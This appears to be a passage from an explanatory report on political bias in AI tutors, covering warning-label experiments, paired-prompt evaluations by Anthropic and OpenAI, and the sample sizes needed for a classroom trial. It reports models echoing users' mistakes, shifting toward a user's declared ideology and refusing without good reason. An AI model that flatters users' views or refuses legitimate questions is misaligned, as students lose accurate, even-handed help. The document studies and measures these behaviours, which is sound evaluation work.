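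Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read that the same model leaned right. The warning therefore made people harder to persuade whether or not the model had the bias it described. In this experiment, it also made them less likely to give up a mistaken belief. About 34% of people who read no warning abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. A school that put such a warning on every lesson would make students harder to steer on contested questions, but they would also learn less about settled ones.

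Telling a whole class that the tutor leans left raises another difficulty. Conservative students may argue back harder, while liberal students learn that the tutor favours their views. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't tell any participants that the model favoured their own party, so it is unclear how the liberal students would react. If the tutor did lean left and only the conservatives resisted it, the two groups would end up further apart than if the class hadn't been told.

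Preliminary evidence suggests that teaching people to write better prompts is not enough by itself. Halfway through their experiment, Koyuturk and colleagues showed everyone a short video about AI and sycophancy. They then taught 28 people general rules for clear prompts and the other 32 to leave out their assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

Afterwards, the model was less likely to put items the second group had misplaced in exactly the same positions in its own ranking. But it still repeated their mistakes about as often, and their final rankings were no more accurate than the first group's. With only 60 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The participants were 50 years old on average and worked on problems with expert answers, so a class of teenagers arguing about gun laws might respond differently.

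### Giving the tutor the same task from both sides

A school can test a tutor's text before any student uses it. A paired-prompt test gives a model the same task twice, with the political or moral side reversed, and compares the answers. In 2025 Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. The main score measured even-handedness, or whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that defended one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in bullet points would score badly.

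Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. These models are now old, and the test conditions differed somewhat. Anthropic gave its own models a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, and gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt.

Anthropic also checked its grader, Claude, against GPT-5. The two models agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Models are therefore consistent graders, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall says that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and argues that companies shouldn't have their own models grade them.

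OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded whether the replies gave personal opinions, covered only one side, amplified the user's slant, dismissed the user's view or refused without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Bias appeared mostly on charged questions, and the charged liberal ones increased it most.

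Stray and colleagues found that people approved less of models' replies to charged questions than of their replies to neutral questions on the same issues. A student's angry first draft may be more like a charged question than a neutral one. OpenAI estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's replies shows any sign of political bias, but most of those replies have nothing to do with politics, while nearly all replies in a lesson on gun laws would.

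OpenAI's liberal and conservative questions don't match exactly, either. On immigration, the charged liberal question is about children who die seeking asylum, and the charged conservative one is about sending the military to the border, so fair answers to them would differ. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so the results don't cover a tutor that finds its own sources.

Anthropic's test evaluates one reply at a time, but a tutor can treat students unequally over a whole lesson. To test for this, a developer could write two drafts on gun laws with the same structure, equally good evidence and opposite conclusions, and have a simulated student submit each one. The developer would then count the objections, revision requests and praise each draft receives. People from both sides should judge how strong the objections are, since counts don't measure strength.

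One pair of lessons is weak evidence because a model's replies vary randomly. Suppose the tutor accepts the first revision from 60% of supporters and 50% of opponents. The developer would need nearly 400 simulated lessons for each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is practical because simulated lessons cost little to run.

The simulated students should also vary in the politics they declare. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites research in Brazil in which a large set of models moved toward whatever ideology the user declared, so a test that never mentions the student's politics could miss this effect. The language of the lesson also matters. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which adapts Anthropic's method, finds that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the request. Its measure is useful for tutors because it compares how much a model hedges or refuses on each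 side.

Test results also go out of date. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants first rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, but when the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025, participants rated Grok as the most left-leaning. In 2026, Stray and colleagues found that Grok was the only model whose default answers did not get more approval from liberals than from conservatives. The studies used different measures, which may explain some of the difference, but a school should repeat its tests whenever the model behind its tutor changes.

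### When balanced text has unbalanced effects

A tutor could pass every test of what it writes and still move a class toward one side. Suppose it gives each student four equally strong arguments, two for tighter gun laws and two against, and each argument moves a student one point toward its side only if she hasn't heard it before. If the class already knows both arguments for tighter laws from the news, only the two against are new, so the balanced lesson moves every student two points against tighter laws.

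That movement might be learning, since the students had missed half of the debate. It might also be unfair, if the tutor chose familiar arguments for one side when it could have chosen new ones. A paired-prompt test doesn't detect the movement, so it can't distinguish these cases.

Slanted models can also have no detectable effect on opinions, as in the ordinary conversations in Aldahoul's study. A paired-prompt test is therefore useful for finding tutors that treat students unequally, which is a fault in itself, but learning whether a tutor changes students' opinions requires asking the students.

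### A trial with real learners

Researchers could recruit students aged 16 to 18, about half of whom support tighter gun laws and half of whom oppose them, and randomly assign the students on each side to three groups. One group would work with the AI tutor for a term and another with human tutors. The third would read the same material and write the same essays without a tutor.

The course should cover several contested questions, worded so that the left-leaning answer is sometimes "agree" and sometimes "disagree". It should also include a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, to check that the tutor still corrects false beliefs.

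Students would state their positions, say how sure they are and list their reasons before the first lesson, just after the last one and six months later. Each time, they would also take a reasoning test on an unfamiliar topic without help. For example, they might have to find a flaw in an argument for school uniforms and one in an argument against them. The markers shouldn't know which group a student belongs to.

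Comparing the AI group with the group that had no tutor would show how far the tutor moved opinions and whether it improved reasoning. The human tutors provide a standard for judging those results. If AI and human tutors both move a class's opinions by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, the shift may come from good arguments that any tutor would raise. Human tutors have leanings too, so the researchers should hire them from both sides and give each one a mix of students.

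If the AI group's opinions have shifted more than the other groups', the researchers still need to find out why. After the six-month survey, they could give everyone a long briefing in which supporters of each side make their own best case, then ask for opinions again. If the AI group moves back toward the others, the tutor probably left out something important. If it doesn't, the students' reasons may have held up against the fuller arguments, though stubbornness would produce the same result.

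#### How many learners the trial needs

A target of 0.1 standard deviations is sensible because that is how much of a slanted chatbot's effect remained after three weeks in Velez's test on social media. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between students' earlier and later answers. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If the researchers ignore the earlier answers, r is 0 and n is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570.

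Earlier answers help because they explain much of the variation in later ones. A student who strongly supported tighter laws in September will probably still support them in March, whatever tutor she had.

| Correlation between earlier and later answers | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 |
| 0.37 | 1,350 |
| 0.5 | 1,180 |
| 0.7 | 800 |
| 0.94 | 180 |

The assumed correlation can therefore make a trial look almost nine times cheaper. A correlation of 0.94 means that students' answers hardly change relative to each other, which is a lot to expect of a single question asked twice, six months apart. The equivalent correlation in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was about 0.37, but they included only people who already held the mistaken belief, and this narrow range of answers lowers the correlation. About 0.7 is a reasonable guess for a mixed group, and a small pilot could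 check it.

Each group needs 800 students to answer the last survey, so if a fifth drop out, each should start with 1,000. Assigning whole classes to a tutor would require more students, because classmates tend to resemble each other. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the trial would need 2.2 times as many. Assigning students individually avoids most of this increase, though friends in different groups may tell each other what their tutors said.

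Hardening and convergence are harder to detect than a directional shift because researchers have to compare how far the tutor moved supporters with how far it moved opponents, and each figure comes from only half the students. Detecting a change of 0.1 in the gap between the sides takes four times as many people, or about 3,200 in each group. With 800 in each group, the trial could detect a change of 0.2, which is about the size of the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found.

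Human tutors would be the largest expense, but their group of students can be smaller. Suppose 1,000 students with the AI tutor, 1,000 with no tutor and 400 with human tutors all finish the trial, and the correlation is 0.7. The trial could then detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations between the AI tutor and no tutor, and about 0.12 between the AI tutor and human tutors.
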